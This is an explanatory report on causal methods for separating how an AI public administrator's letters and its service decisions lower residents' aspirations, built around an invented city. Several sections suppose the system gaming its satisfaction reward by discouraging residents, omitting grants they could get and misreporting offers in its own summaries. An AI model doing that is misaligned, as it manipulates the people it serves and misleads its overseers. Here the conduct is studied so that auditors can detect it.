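# Separating the effect of messages from the effect of service changes when people's aspirations fall under an AI administrator

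## Why a fall in aspirations has two possible causes

An AI system that helps run a public administration can change both what people receive and what the administration tells them. Either change can alter how much people want for themselves. If their aspirations fall after such a system takes over, the cause may be worse circumstances, the system's letters and replies, or both. The right remedy depends on the cause. Adding training places will do little for people who didn't apply because a letter discouraged them, while people who face a two-year queue need more than a kinder letter.

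The example from here on is an invented city. In one of its districts, an AI system allocates training places and housing support and writes every letter and chat reply that residents get from the city. The city rewards the system based on residents' reported satisfaction. A survey asks residents what income, home and education they want to reach, and statisticians turn the answers into an aspiration index from 0 to 100. The index is 50 in the system's district and 60 in a comparable district under the old administration.

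Two residents of that district gave the same survey answers for different reasons, which shows why the ten-point fall is hard to interpret. One applied for an electrician's course, waited eleven months without an offer and stopped wanting the trade. The other could have had a place within weeks, but she stopped wanting the trade after a chat reply steered her to a short cleaning course as "a realistic next step".

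An *aspiration* is the level of income, housing, education or other good that a person wants to reach. An *expectation* is the level that the person believes they will have or that a service will deliver; a tenant may aspire to three rooms and expect to stay in one. *Services* are what a person receives from the administration, including amount, quality and waiting time, so a training place after eleven months is a different service from the same place after two. A *message* is anything the system sends to a person, such as a letter, a notice or a chat reply. *Framing* is the part of a message that changes how the stated facts come across without changing the facts themselves. "Forty in a hundred applicants get a place" and "sixty in a hundred applicants get no place" give one fact in two framings. Including the average wait would go beyond framing because it would add a fact.

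### How a satisfaction score can reward lower hopes

The usual argument for why a system scored on satisfaction would lower people's hopes rests on the *expectancy-disconfirmation model*, which came from consumer research. Gregg Van Ryzin of Rutgers University applied the model to city services in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004), using a survey of New Yorkers. In this model, people compare what they get with what they expected. The difference is the *disconfirmation*, which is positive when the service is better than expected and negative when it is worse.

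Satisfaction then has three sources. Good performance raises it directly. Positive disconfirmation raises it and negative disconfirmation lowers it. Expectations may also colour the judgement on their own, as when someone who expects clean streets looks kindly on the street in front of him. Write S for satisfaction, P for perceived performance and E for prior expectation. The simplest equation with all three sources is

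S = a + bP + cE + d(P − E)

where a is a constant and b, c and d are the strengths of performance, colouring and disconfirmation. Collecting terms gives

S = a + (b + d)P + (c − d)E.

If the service stays the same and the expectation falls by one point, satisfaction changes by d − c. When disconfirmation (d) is stronger than colouring (c), a discouraging letter therefore raises satisfaction, and it costs far less than a training place. When colouring is stronger, the letter lowers satisfaction. A similar argument applies to aspirations, since a tenant who has two rooms and wants three would no longer be discontented if they wanted only two. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a training process that tests different wordings and keeps those followed by higher ratings would settle on discouraging ones wherever they raise ratings.

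In Van Ryzin's survey analysis, disconfirmation, the gap between what people expect and what they experience, was fundamental to how New Yorkers judged their services. But his results led him to suggest that managers promote high expectations along with good services, which is the opposite of lowering them.

Van Ryzin went on to test the model with an experiment, described in *Citizen expectations and government performance*. About 1,000 members of an online panel were randomly assigned to read a statement, from an official of a hypothetical city, that either raised or lowered expectations. They then saw a photograph of a cleaner or a dirtier street. The statement changed their expectations and the photograph changed their satisfaction, but the statement had no significant effect on satisfaction, alone or in combination with the photograph. Van Ryzin's explanation is that some people simply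 think well of government, and so report both high expectations and good performance. In surveys of this kind, that general attitude can look like an effect of expectations.

In *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017) repeated the experiment three times with paid online participants in the United States. The first study kept close to the original, the second used much stronger statements and photographs, and the third reversed the order, so participants saw the street before reading the statement. In the table, eta-squared is roughly the share of the variation in satisfaction that a factor accounts for.

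| Study | Participants | Eta-squared, performance | Eta-squared, expectations | Did the two interact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close repeat | 309 | 0.116 | 0.014 | No (p = 0.788) |
| Stronger materials | 173 | 0.682 | 0.047 | No (p = 0.902) |
| Reversed order | 165 | 0.166 | 0.149 | Yes (p = 0.035) |

Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu treated an interaction as the evidence for disconfirmation. They concluded that they had found no disconfirmation, since the interaction in the third study went in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. That test is stricter than necessary, because the linear equation above includes disconfirmation but predicts no interaction. For a system with a satisfaction score, what matters is the sign of c − d, which was the same in all three studies. People who read the optimistic statement were more satisfied with the same street. Grimmelikhuijsen and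 Porumbescu therefore advise managers who want better ratings not to lower expectations on purpose.

The third study is relevant to a system that writes to people after serving them. Participants who had seen the same clean street rated their satisfaction at 5.71 out of 7 if they then read the optimistic statement, and at 3.83 if they read the pessimistic one. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu suspect that the statement worked as an anchor for the earlier impression, though they allow that the order of the questions may have contributed. Either way, describing the service more favorably was an easy way to raise satisfaction in that experiment without improving the service.

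Other results are more consistent with the worry. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu cite experiments James published in 2011 on what people think a service *ought* to deliver, which is closer to an aspiration than a forecast is. He found that high expectations slightly reduced satisfaction. Van der Voet and van den Bekerom (2025), in *Performance information, expectations and satisfaction with public service delivery*, ran a survey experiment with 1,307 Dutch parents and found that expectations deepened the loss of satisfaction when a school's performance declined. *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction* (2024) followed 654 people in Hong Kong through four survey rounds and found that expectations did affect satisfaction, but that their influence could be modest and temporary.

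Researchers disagree on how to read the original experiment. Chen, Dong and colleagues repeated it in Hong Kong and Shenzhen in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory of citizen satisfaction"* (2022). They reported support for Van Ryzin's findings and judged the model promising. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu treat the same findings as a failure of the model's core. The disagreement may arise partly because Van Ryzin's 2013 article contained both an ordinary regression, which fitted the model, and the randomised comparison, which did not.

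The incentive to lower hopes probably exists in some settings and is absent or reversed in others. Judging by the Dutch result, it should be strongest where services are about to get worse. An honest administrator would also have bad news to deliver there, which makes the incentive's effect harder to identify. The street experiments lasted minutes, concerned a city that wasn't the participants' own, and didn't measure what income or home anyone wanted. Scoring an administrator on satisfaction is a good reason to look for an effect of its messages on aspirations, but it isn't evidence that one occurred.

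Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that shrink to fit what seems attainable. The standard illustration is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People can adapt to a real shortage or to mere talk of one, so evidence that residents have adapted is not enough to establish which one they adapted to.

### The paths from the system to aspirations

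In the invented city, the system decides who gets a training place, how much housing support a family receives and how long both take. It also writes messages. Both the services and the messages affect people's aspirations. Research on expectations, the closest well-studied concept, supports both links. Van der Voet and van den Bekerom found that parents' expectations depended on the school's past performance. In Van Ryzin's published experiment, as Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu report it, people who read a pessimistic press release rated their expectations at 3.75 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.61 for people who read an optimistic one.

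Services and messages also affect each other, which causes most of the difficulty in separating their effects. Messages report service changes, so if the system cuts the number of training places, its next letters will give longer waiting times and sound gloomier. An analyst who sees gloomy letters and low aspirations together may blame the wording for an effect of the cut.

Messages can also change which services people receive, because people mostly receive what they apply for and messages affect whether they apply. Ramos (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, notes that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork and eligibility checks are too hard. In South Korea's pilot of AI Government24, a chat assistant for public services, 54.9% of users between March and June 2026 picked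 a service that the assistant had recommended and went on to apply, according to the technology vendor Cognizant's summary in *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026). The figure has no comparison group, so an unknown share of those people would have applied anyway. Still, a chat reply that leaves out the housing grant could reduce the number of residents who get it, and the city's records would then show a drop in services that was caused by a message.

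Lower aspirations also reinforce themselves over time, because a resident who wants less applies for less, receives less, and has less reason to want more the next year.

Local conditions affect services, messages and aspirations. If a factory closes in the system's district, employers withdraw training places, the letters list fewer vacancies, and residents lower their aspirations because their neighbours are out of work. All three would get worse even if neither services nor messages influenced aspirations. The closure is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes variables move together whether or not one affects another. The general attitude toward government that Van Ryzin describes is another confounder. The choice of district can introduce a third, because if the city gave the system its most troubled district, part of the ten-point gap may predate the system.

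A *mediator*, by contrast, lies on the path from cause to outcome. Services and messages are both mediators between the system and aspirations, and applications are a mediator between messages and services. An analyst has to treat mediators and confounders differently. Comparing districts with the same history of factory closures prevents the effect of the closures from being mistaken for an effect of the system. Comparing only residents who waited equally long removes part of the system's real effect, namely whatever it did to aspirations by making people wait. Only some questions call for removing that part, so the investigator has to decide which question to answer before choosing the comparison.

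### How close existing systems come

The hypothetical system decides which services people receive, writes the messages they read, and is rewarded for their satisfaction. Governments have begun to offer the public conversational systems on a large scale, but they let AI decide entitlements much less often. Judging by officials' and reporters' accounts, none of the 2026 deployments and plans described below optimises a population's wellbeing score while controlling both services and messages. Such a system might exist without publicity, but there is no known case to study.

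The United Arab Emirates comes closest to having an AI administrator. In April its cabinet announced that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, would deliver half of government services within two years. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, gave administrative measures of success, which The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026) lists as speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. In November the government presented Mira, an assistant due to open to the public in March 2027. An official quoted in Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026) said Mira will hold people's data and documents, work out which service they need and proactively apply for it on their behalf. The first services include residency, identity documents, education and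 health. Messages and applications would then pass through one system, which would make their effects hard to separate.

WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026), a report by the state news agency, says that Sheikh Mohammed told government employees at the launch that "the true measure of success lies in people's satisfaction and quality of life". That was an instruction to staff. The strategy that the cabinet approved two days later has other targets, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026): AI agents in half of government operations, at least 50% less time for those operations, and a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of outputs. Neither report describes Mira as learning from satisfaction scores or as deciding who is entitled to what. But Gokulan's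 *UAE's next AI leap* (2026) describes an ambition to give AI an active role in decision-making, so Mira may later make entitlement decisions.

South Korea is moving in a similar direction. CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports that the country's science minister announced a free public AI service for 15 December 2026, with a chatbot for taxes and government certificates. Later versions should find government programmes for people and submit the applications, according to TechRadar's *'Other governments will be watching this closely'* (2026).

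British systems mostly supply messages and leave services to people. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026) explains that GOV.UK Chat uses official guidance to answer questions about childcare, apprenticeships and first-home schemes. The same department's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* (2026) announced an optional assistant, developed with the AI company Anthropic, to give job seekers career advice. Few official messages bear more directly on a person's aspirations than career advice. The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) says that government engineers will start work in Liverpool in January 2027 on tools to guide 16 to 24-year-olds into jobs and training, and that trained professionals will always make the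 decisions about support. Separating the AI's guidance from decisions about support would help an investigator only partly, because the advisers will see what the AI tells them. Ramos finds that a significant share of government AI in the United States looks for fraud, noncompliance and operational risk, with less attention to making access easier.

Wellbeing was an official target before any of these systems existed. The UAE created a minister of state for happiness in 2016 (Semafor, *Dubai marks 10 years of minister of state for happiness*, 2026). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Rethinking EU AI policy* (2026) argues that AI companies seeking public subsidies should have to predict measurable benefits for public happiness and answer for delivering them. The proposal does not call for training a system on a happiness score, but a company on those terms would still have a reason to tune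 its product to the measure. The invented city's arrangement could come about that way without any government ordering it.

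## Choosing what "due to the messages" means

The ten-point gap in the invented city is between a district where services and messages are both old and one where both are new. Two mixed arrangements are also possible. The old administration's staff could write the letters about the AI system's decisions, or the system could write the letters about the staff's decisions. Suppose the districts were alike before the system arrived, and an investigator somehow knew the average aspiration index under all four arrangements.

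| | Old messages | New messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Old services** | 60 | 57 |
| **New services** | 56 | 50 |

Even with all four numbers, the question "how much of the fall is due to the messages?" has more than one answer. The new messages lower the index by 3 points where services are old (60 to 57) and by 6 where services are new (56 to 50). The new services lower it by 4 points under the old messages and by 7 under the new ones. Taken separately, the two changes cost 3 and 4 points, which makes 7, yet together they cost 10. The remaining 3 points are the *interaction*, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

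(50 − 60) − (57 − 60) − (56 − 60) = −3.

Such an interaction can arise if a discouraging letter is more convincing to people who have already waited eleven months than to people who got a place in two months.

### Why the percentage depends on the order

An analyst who starts from the old arrangement and changes the messages first will attribute 3 points of the fall to the messages and 7 to the services, so the messages account for 30% of the fall. One who changes the services first will attribute 4 points to the services and 6 to the messages, so the messages account for 60%. Both are correct, but they differ because each attributes the interaction to whichever change came last.

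The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each cause's effect over the possible orders of adding the causes. It gives the messages 4.5 points, or 45%. The rule treats both causes alike, which is attractive for apportioning blame. But no two cells of the table differ by 4.5 points, so the figure doesn't predict what would happen if the city changed anything.

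Sometimes the changes happened in a known order. If the letters changed in January and the services in June, the index would have dropped by 3 points and then by 7, and it would be accurate to report that. A city that made the same changes in the reverse order would still end at 50, but it would attribute 60% of the drop to the messages.

A single percentage is therefore a convention unless the interaction is zero. If the bottom right cell had been 53, the messages would have accounted for 3 of the 7 points lost, in either order. Even then the answer would depend on the scale, because an analyst comparing ratios instead of differences would find a slight interaction in the same four numbers.

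Percentages become harder to interpret when the causes have opposite effects. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026), a theoretical paper, divides the net gain from giving people informative feedback into three parts, which in its numerical example are 279%, −497% and 317% of the gain. These figures are correct, but they are so large because the opposing effects nearly cancel, leaving a small net gain. If encouraging letters in the invented city added 8 points while service cuts took away 9, the messages would "explain" −800% of a one-point fall. Reporting the effects in points, preferably along with all four averages, avoids this problem.

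### Which effect answers which question

Most of the names statisticians use for these differences come from *mediation analysis*, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Pearl (2013) formally defined several of these differences in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001. Here the cause is the switch to the AI administration and the mediator is services. Any effect that does not pass through services counts as direct, which in this example means the effect of the messages.

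Y(m, s) denotes a resident's aspirations under messages m and services s, where 0 means old and 1 means new. S(0) denotes the services the resident would get under the old administration, S(1) those under the AI system, and E the average over residents.

| Effect | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, S(1))] − E[Y(0, S(0))] | −10 | What did the switch do altogether? |
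| Controlled direct effect, old services | E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)] | −3 | What would the new messages do if the city gave everyone the old services? |
| Controlled direct effect, new services | E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 1)] | −6 | What do the new messages do, given the new services? |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, S(0))] − E[Y(0, S(0))] | −3 | What would the switch have done if it had left each person's services alone? |
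| Natural indirect effect, old messages | E[Y(0, S(1))] − E[Y(0, S(0))] | −4 | What would the service changes have done without the new messages? |
| Natural indirect effect, new messages | E[Y(1, S(1))] − E[Y(1, S(0))] | −7 | What do the service changes do, given the new messages? |

The last two rows share a name because authors define the natural indirect effect differently. Pearl measures it from the old baseline, which gives −4. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) measures it with the new direct influence already in place, which gives −7. Only the −7 version and the natural direct effect add up to the total of −10. Readers of a report that gives "the natural indirect effect" need to check which formula its author used.

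An official who asks "what if we rewrote the messages now?" needs the −6. Her district already has the new services and she plans to keep them, so the relevant comparison is in the bottom row of the table. The −3 would suit a city that is considering letting an AI system write its letters but not allocate its services. The −6 compares the system's messages with the old ones, and messages better than the old ones might have a larger effect. It also describes people who have lived under one arrangement or the other. A resident who gave up on the electrician's trade last year may not return to it just because this year's letter is kinder, so rewriting the messages now could recover less than six points.

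In the table of effects, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at old services because "old services" has meant the same setting for everyone. The two effects differ when services vary between people. Suppose waiting time is the only service that changed. Under the old administration, three in four applicants waited two months and the rest waited eleven, and the AI system reverses those proportions. The following averages fit the four-cell table.

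| District | Index after a two-month wait | Index after an eleven-month wait | Share waiting two months | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old administration | 62 | 54 | 75% | 60 |
| AI system | 60.5 | 46.5 | 25% | 50 |

Assume for now that people with the same wait differ between districts only in the messages they read. If the city gave everyone a two-month wait, the new messages would lower aspirations by 1.5 points. If it gave everyone an eleven-month wait, they would lower them by 7.5. Both are controlled direct effects. The natural direct effect leaves each person with the wait the old administration would have given them, so it is the average of these two effects, weighted by the share of people who had each wait under that administration. This gives 0.75 × (−1.5) + 0.25 × (−7.5) = −3. Weighting by today's shares instead gives −6, which is the effect the official needs.

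Pearl describes the controlled direct effect as prescriptive and the natural direct effect as descriptive. He imagines a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because he takes no aspirin without it, but it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor prescribes aspirin whether or not he takes the drug. Similarly, a gloomy letter might have no natural direct effect on a resident whose wait would have been short under the old administration, but still harm her badly when her wait is long.

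Natural effects have a practical drawback. Y(1, S(0)) combines the AI system's letters with the wait the same person would have had under the old administration, and nobody can observe that wait once she lives under the system. Statisticians call this a *cross-world* quantity because it takes values from two courses of events that cannot both happen. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) therefore treats the natural direct effect as empirically meaningful only if somebody specifies how to carry out the intervention in practice.

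### Splitting the system in two

One solution is to divide the cause into parts instead of fixing the mediator. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) develop this idea, which Robins and Richardson first proposed in 2010, in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*. They imagine a trial in which one group of smokers quits and the other continues, and researchers record high blood pressure and later heart attacks. They want to know how much of the harm from smoking bypasses blood pressure. A cross-world analysis would consider smokers who have the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Robins and colleagues instead consider smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine is the only part of a cigarette that raises blood pressure, and it harms the heart in no other way, both approaches give the same answer, and the second concerns people a doctor could examine.

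*Separable effects* are the effects of such components, which an experimenter could assign separately. A full trial would have four arms: ordinary cigarettes, nicotine-free cigarettes, nicotine alone, and neither. In the invented city, the service component is the part of the system's policy that decides who gets what and when, and the message component is the part that writes. Assigning each separately produces the four cells of the opening table, so every number is the result of an arrangement that the city could try. The dependence on order remains, since the message component's effect is still −3 with the old service component and −6 with the new one.

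Sometimes two arms are enough to work out all four. The smoking trial contains only people with both components and people with neither, but Robins and colleagues show how to calculate the result for nicotine-free cigarettes from those two groups. The calculation takes the heart-attack rate among smokers at each level of blood pressure and weights it by how common that level is among non-smokers. The city's equivalent for old services and new messages takes the index at each wait from the AI system's district and the proportions from the old one:

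0.75 × 60.5 + 0.25 × 46.5 = 57.

Swapping the districts gives 0.25 × 62 + 0.75 × 54 = 56 for new services and old messages, so we now have both missing cells.

This works only under strict conditions. The message component must not influence waits. The service component must influence aspirations only through waits, so that the allocation rule makes no difference to aspirations among people who read the same kind of letter and waited equally long. No unrecorded cause may affect both waits and aspirations, and every length of wait must occur in both districts. Robins and colleagues prove a general version for cases where every relevant variable is recorded, showing that two arms identify the mixed ones only if no variable responds directly to both components.

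The invented city probably fails these conditions, because its messages affect who applies. Investigators who have only existing records may also struggle to defend such conditions. A four-arm trial yields the four averages without assuming them, and it can show when they fail. Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Separable Effects*, note that researchers can check whether a component affects the intermediate variable by comparing arms that differ only in that component. If residents under the same allocation rule receive fewer training places when the AI system writes to them, the messages are affecting services. The message component's effect then includes the effect of the lost places, and isolating the effect of the words would require places that don't depend on who applies.

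An AI administrator suits this approach better than most causes do. "Living under an AI administration" combines several things, and it is hard to say what it would mean to change it and nothing else. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, face a similar difficulty with a mathematics question that pupils could answer only if they knew how many wheels bicycles and tricycles have. Nobody can assign a pupil to be a native English speaker, so Suk and Lyu examine components that a teacher can change, such as vocabulary. The city's task is easier because the system produces allocation decisions and letters as separate outputs. The city's engineers can send the system's decision to the training office and have someone else write to the resident.

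Even if a single model produces both outputs, the city could change what each part of the process receives. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes *counterfactual randomization*, in which an experimenter passes a changed value to one mechanism while the others receive the original. The city could instruct a letter-writing module to write under the old rules while the allocation module ran as usual. The components also don't have to be physical parts of the original system. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that chemists alter slightly so that it no longer causes nausea. The new molecule isn't a piece of the old one. Similarly, clerks who follow the old guidelines can stand in for the old message component.

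However, the reassembled system must behave like the original. If the new service component and the new message component give an index of 53 when assigned separately, but the AI system as it actually ran gave 50, the split has missed something, perhaps that the system timed its letters to its decisions. Adding two arms, one with the old administration undivided and one with the new, would show such a discrepancy. Robins and colleagues mention a six-arm trial of that kind.

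### Where the definitions disagree

Separable effects describe what happens when someone changes a component. Researchers disagree about whether they also describe the effect that passed through services. Chen and Lin compare them with natural effects and with *interventional* effects, which give each person a mediator value drawn at random from those that similar people would have. Their test is that an indirect effect should be zero if, for every individual, either the cause leaves the mediator unchanged or the mediator leaves the outcome unchanged.

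Natural indirect effects pass this test, but interventional ones can fail it. In a variation on the city example, suppose the AI system lengthens waits only for residents whose aspirations don't respond to waiting, and leaves the other residents' waits short. Nobody's aspirations fall because of a longer wait. But assigning the new waits at random would give some long ones to residents who do respond, so the interventional effect would include a fall in aspirations from longer waits that the system never caused.

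Separable effects pass if each component acts only through its own path in every individual. Chen and Lin prove that the separable indirect effect can also fail if this holds only on average, with individual effects cancelling out. A four-arm trial can check the averages but not every individual, so the condition investigators can test does not guarantee the interpretation they may want.

The problem is harder when the cause affects a third variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. In Chen and Lin's example, prenatal care may reduce smoking, which affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. In the city, the decision to apply could be such a variable, because it affects services and the effort of applying may also strengthen the wish for the trade. Chen and Lin find that separable effects cannot then capture the whole indirect effect. They can still calculate the natural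 indirect effect if the cause and the mediator do not interact on average, but the city's −3 violates that condition.

Chen and Lin conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three, though its assumptions are untestable. Robins and colleagues think their own theory does not need cross-world quantities. The separable effect is more useful for a city deciding what to change, since it predicts the result of an available action whether or not it passes Chen and Lin's test. An auditor who states that residents' hopes fell *because* their services got worse is making a claim about mediation and has to accept assumptions that no trial can verify.

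### Holding the rule fixed, not the text

The cell for old services and new messages is ambiguous until the investigator defines "new messages". In the AI system's district, a typical letter tells an applicant to expect an eleven-month wait, but most people with old services wait two months. If the investigator sent these people the system's letters word for word, the letters would be false, and any fall in aspirations would partly reflect a service cut that never took place.

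The way out is to hold the *message rule* fixed, meaning the procedure that turns a person's situation into text. Write R₀ for the old rule, R₁ for the AI system's, and R(s) for the text that a rule produces about services s. The four cells then contain these texts:

| | Old rule | AI system's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Old services (s₀)** | R₀(s₀) | R₁(s₀) |
| **New services (s₁)** | R₀(s₁) | R₁(s₁) |

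In both cells of the top row, an applicant with a two-month wait is told that the wait is two months. The cells differ in what the AI system does with that fact, such as calling the cleaning course "realistic" or leaving out the housing grant. The message effect at services s is the average of Y(R₁(s), s) − Y(R₀(s), s). Both texts are about services that people actually receive.

Medicine has long made the same distinction. *Encoding and Inference on Separable Effects for Sustained Treatments* (González-Pérez, Wanis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial that assigned one group of patients to a target blood pressure of 120 and another to 140. Doctors adjusted the medicines as readings came in, so two patients in the same group might take different pills, and one patient's pills might change from month to month. The trial set the protocol that determined the pills, much as a message rule sets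 how messages are written.

Keeping the text fixed would be just as misleading in the opposite cell. The old letters promised a place in two months. If residents kept receiving them after waits had grown to eleven months, they might hold on to their aspirations for a while because they had been deceived. Pearl notes that a firm might want to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing that it had made a decision. Measuring the effect of a false letter about a cut answers that kind of question, which is legitimate but is of little help in deciding what an honest city should do.

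A fixed rule can still produce false messages. If the AI system's rule overstates waits, the overstatement is part of the rule, and its consequences are part of the message effect. If the system keeps learning, its rule may change between January and June, so the investigator has to either freeze one version or treat the learning procedure itself as the rule.

Under a fixed rule, the text of the messages still changes when services change. Part of the 4-point drop that the new services cause under the old rule may come from the longer wait itself, and part from reading an accurate letter that states it. Both parts belong to the service effect, because an honest administration that made the same cut would have had to send similar news.

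### What people learn from a cut

People also draw conclusions from a cut when no letter comes with it. A resident who waits eleven months may conclude that electricians are no longer in demand, or that the city doesn't expect much of people from her district. She may lower her aspirations because of that conclusion rather than the wait itself. The service effect includes such inferences, so it depends on why people think the cut happened.

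Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson (2020), in *The Commensurability Problem*, analyse this difficulty with the example of a government that responds to protests. A protest has the direct effect of disrupting the city, and it is also evidence of how angry people are. In their model, angry citizens always protest, and less angry ones protest only when it is easy, for instance in good weather. Suppose that good and bad weather are equally likely and that the government initially sees an even chance that citizens are angry. If it does not know what the weather was, a protest raises its estimate to two in three. If it knows the weather was good, its estimate stays at one in two, because citizens would have protested either way. If it knows the weather was bad, it becomes certain that they are angry. The government can therefore respond to the same protest in three different ways, depending on what it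 knows about the weather.

Researchers often use the weather to estimate the effect of protests because it is as good as random, but governments can see the weather too. Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson prove that when decision-makers can see the source of variation and it changes what they infer, the estimate almost never equals the total effect of a change from a hidden source. The estimate can still isolate the direct effect if people infer nothing, on average, from the change that the researcher studies, and if the total effect is the sum of the direct and informational effects.

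In the city, a publicly announced lottery for training places plays the same role as sunshine. Residents who know that chance gave them an eleven-month wait learn nothing from it about the trade or the city's opinion of them. A trial built on the lottery could find a service effect of −2 where an ordinary cut under the same message rule has an effect of −4, and both numbers could be right. The −2 would be the effect of waiting alone if the effects of waiting and of what residents infer from the wait are additive. They may not be, since a long wait could do more damage to someone who already believes that the trade has no future.

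The message rule also matters here because letters can explain a cut. Suppose letters under the old rule say that two employers have withdrawn and that places will return in April, while letters under the AI system's rule give only the new waiting time. Residents with identical waits would draw different conclusions, and the same cut could lower aspirations by 4 points under the old rule and 7 under the new one. What people infer from the cut under a given rule is part of the service effect at that rule. The extra discouragement from omitting the explanation is part of the message effect, and the city could remove it without adding training places.

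## Recording services, messages and aspirations

To estimate any of these effects, an investigator has to know what each resident received, what the system wrote to them and what they wanted afterwards. Every entry needs a date, because services can explain only the aspirations that residents report later. However, *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which more than half of the studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time. If the city did that, it couldn't rule out that residents first lost interest in a trade, then stopped answering the training office and waited longer as a result.

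### What people received

"Services" covers several facts, which usually sit in different offices. For the electrician's course they would be these.

| Fact | What to record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Whether the resident qualifies for a funded place | Eligibility rules, checked by a clerk |
| Offer | Whether and when the college held a place for her | College admissions list |
| Uptake | Whether she started and whether she finished | Attendance register |
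| Amount | Hours of teaching, or money paid | Timetable, payment ledger |
| Quality | Class size, pass rate | Inspection and examination records |
| Waiting time | Days from her first request to her first class | Dated request, attendance register |

A city that records only uptake can't distinguish a resident who never got an offer from one who turned an offer down after a discouraging chat reply. The city should also record who applied, since messages affect whether people apply.

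Average waiting times come out too low if they count only people who have started a service, because those with the longest waits are still in the queue. If ten residents ask for a place, four start after two months and six are still waiting at month eleven, the average wait among those who started is two months, even though the other six have already waited eleven. Recording the date of each request and each resident's current status avoids this error.

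These facts should come from the offices that deliver the services rather than from the AI system's own summaries, because the satisfaction score that shapes the system's letters may also shape its summaries. The system may also log an "offer" when it sends the letter, whether or not the college has a free place. Errors in the service record would then depend on the messages, which makes them much harder to correct than random errors.

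### What the system wrote

The message log should hold the full text and time of each message, whether the resident opened it, and the facts available to the system at that moment, including the waiting time in its database and the courses and grants open to the resident. For a chat, it should also include the resident's questions. Without a record of the available facts, nobody could notice that a reply had left out the housing grant or later separate the framing from the facts. The wording of an unopened letter can't have discouraged anyone, but comparing only the people who opened their letters would mislead if hopeful people open more of them.

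The log should also include the probability that the system would choose each message it sent. Suppose 100 residents with long waits have an average index of 50, 100 with short waits have an average of 60, and a discouraging letter has no effect on anyone. The system sends that letter to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and a plain letter to everyone else. Recipients of the discouraging letter then average 52 and the others 58, only because the system sent the discouraging letter mostly to residents with long waits.

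An analyst who has the probabilities can weight each resident by one divided by the probability of the letter they got. The 80 long-waiters with the discouraging letter then count as 80/0.8 = 100 people, and the 20 short-waiters with it count as 20/0.2 = 100. After the same calculation for the plain letter, both letter groups average 55 and the gap disappears. The method works even when the system's choice depended on details the analyst never sees, provided the logged probabilities are the true ones. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) states more generally that when a designer sets the probabilities, the absence of confounding "holds by construction".

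This requires some randomness in which letter the system sends. If it always sends the discouraging letter to people with long waits, the log contains no records of such people reading the plain one. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods cannot evaluate an action when past data contain no results for it.

If the system varied its messages but nobody logged the probability of sending each one, an analyst can estimate those probabilities from how often similar residents got each message. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) does this for advertisements and sets a minimum for the estimates, because dividing by a tiny probability would let a few people dominate the result. If the minimum is very low, the estimates have to be extremely accurate. Estimation is a fallback, since logging the true probabilities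 takes almost no effort.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a text on systems that learn by trial which action works best, describes how to build such a log. When the software chooses an action, it records the situation, the action and the probability of choosing that action, with a unique identifier for matching them to an outcome that arrives later. One typical mistake is to record the final action after another rule has overridden the original choice. If a clerk rewrites a letter, the city should therefore keep both the system's draft and the version that was sent.

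When a system composes every letter afresh, any exact wording has a tiny probability and will probably never recur, so its probability cannot be used to compare groups. The city could instead have the system draw a writing instruction, such as "mention the short course first", at random from a short list with fixed probabilities. The system would log the instruction drawn, the resulting text and the model version.

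### What people want

The *Online Supplement for "Aspiring to a Better Future"* (Orkin, Garlick and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact questions from a household survey in Kenya. For income, assets and the schooling of one named child, interviewers asked respondents about the current level, then the level they would like to reach, and then the level they thought they would reach. The income and asset questions looked ten years ahead. The survey defined income to include money from government programmes. The city should also state whether such money counts as income, because residents who lose housing support will otherwise have to guess.

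Consistency between rounds matters as much as wording. An earlier round of that survey asked about the eldest child, but these children had often left school already and their parents did not expect them to return. The researchers switched to the child closest to 14 and added assets to the survey, but judged the two rounds too different to compare effects over time. The invented city would therefore have to settle its questions before the AI system starts work.

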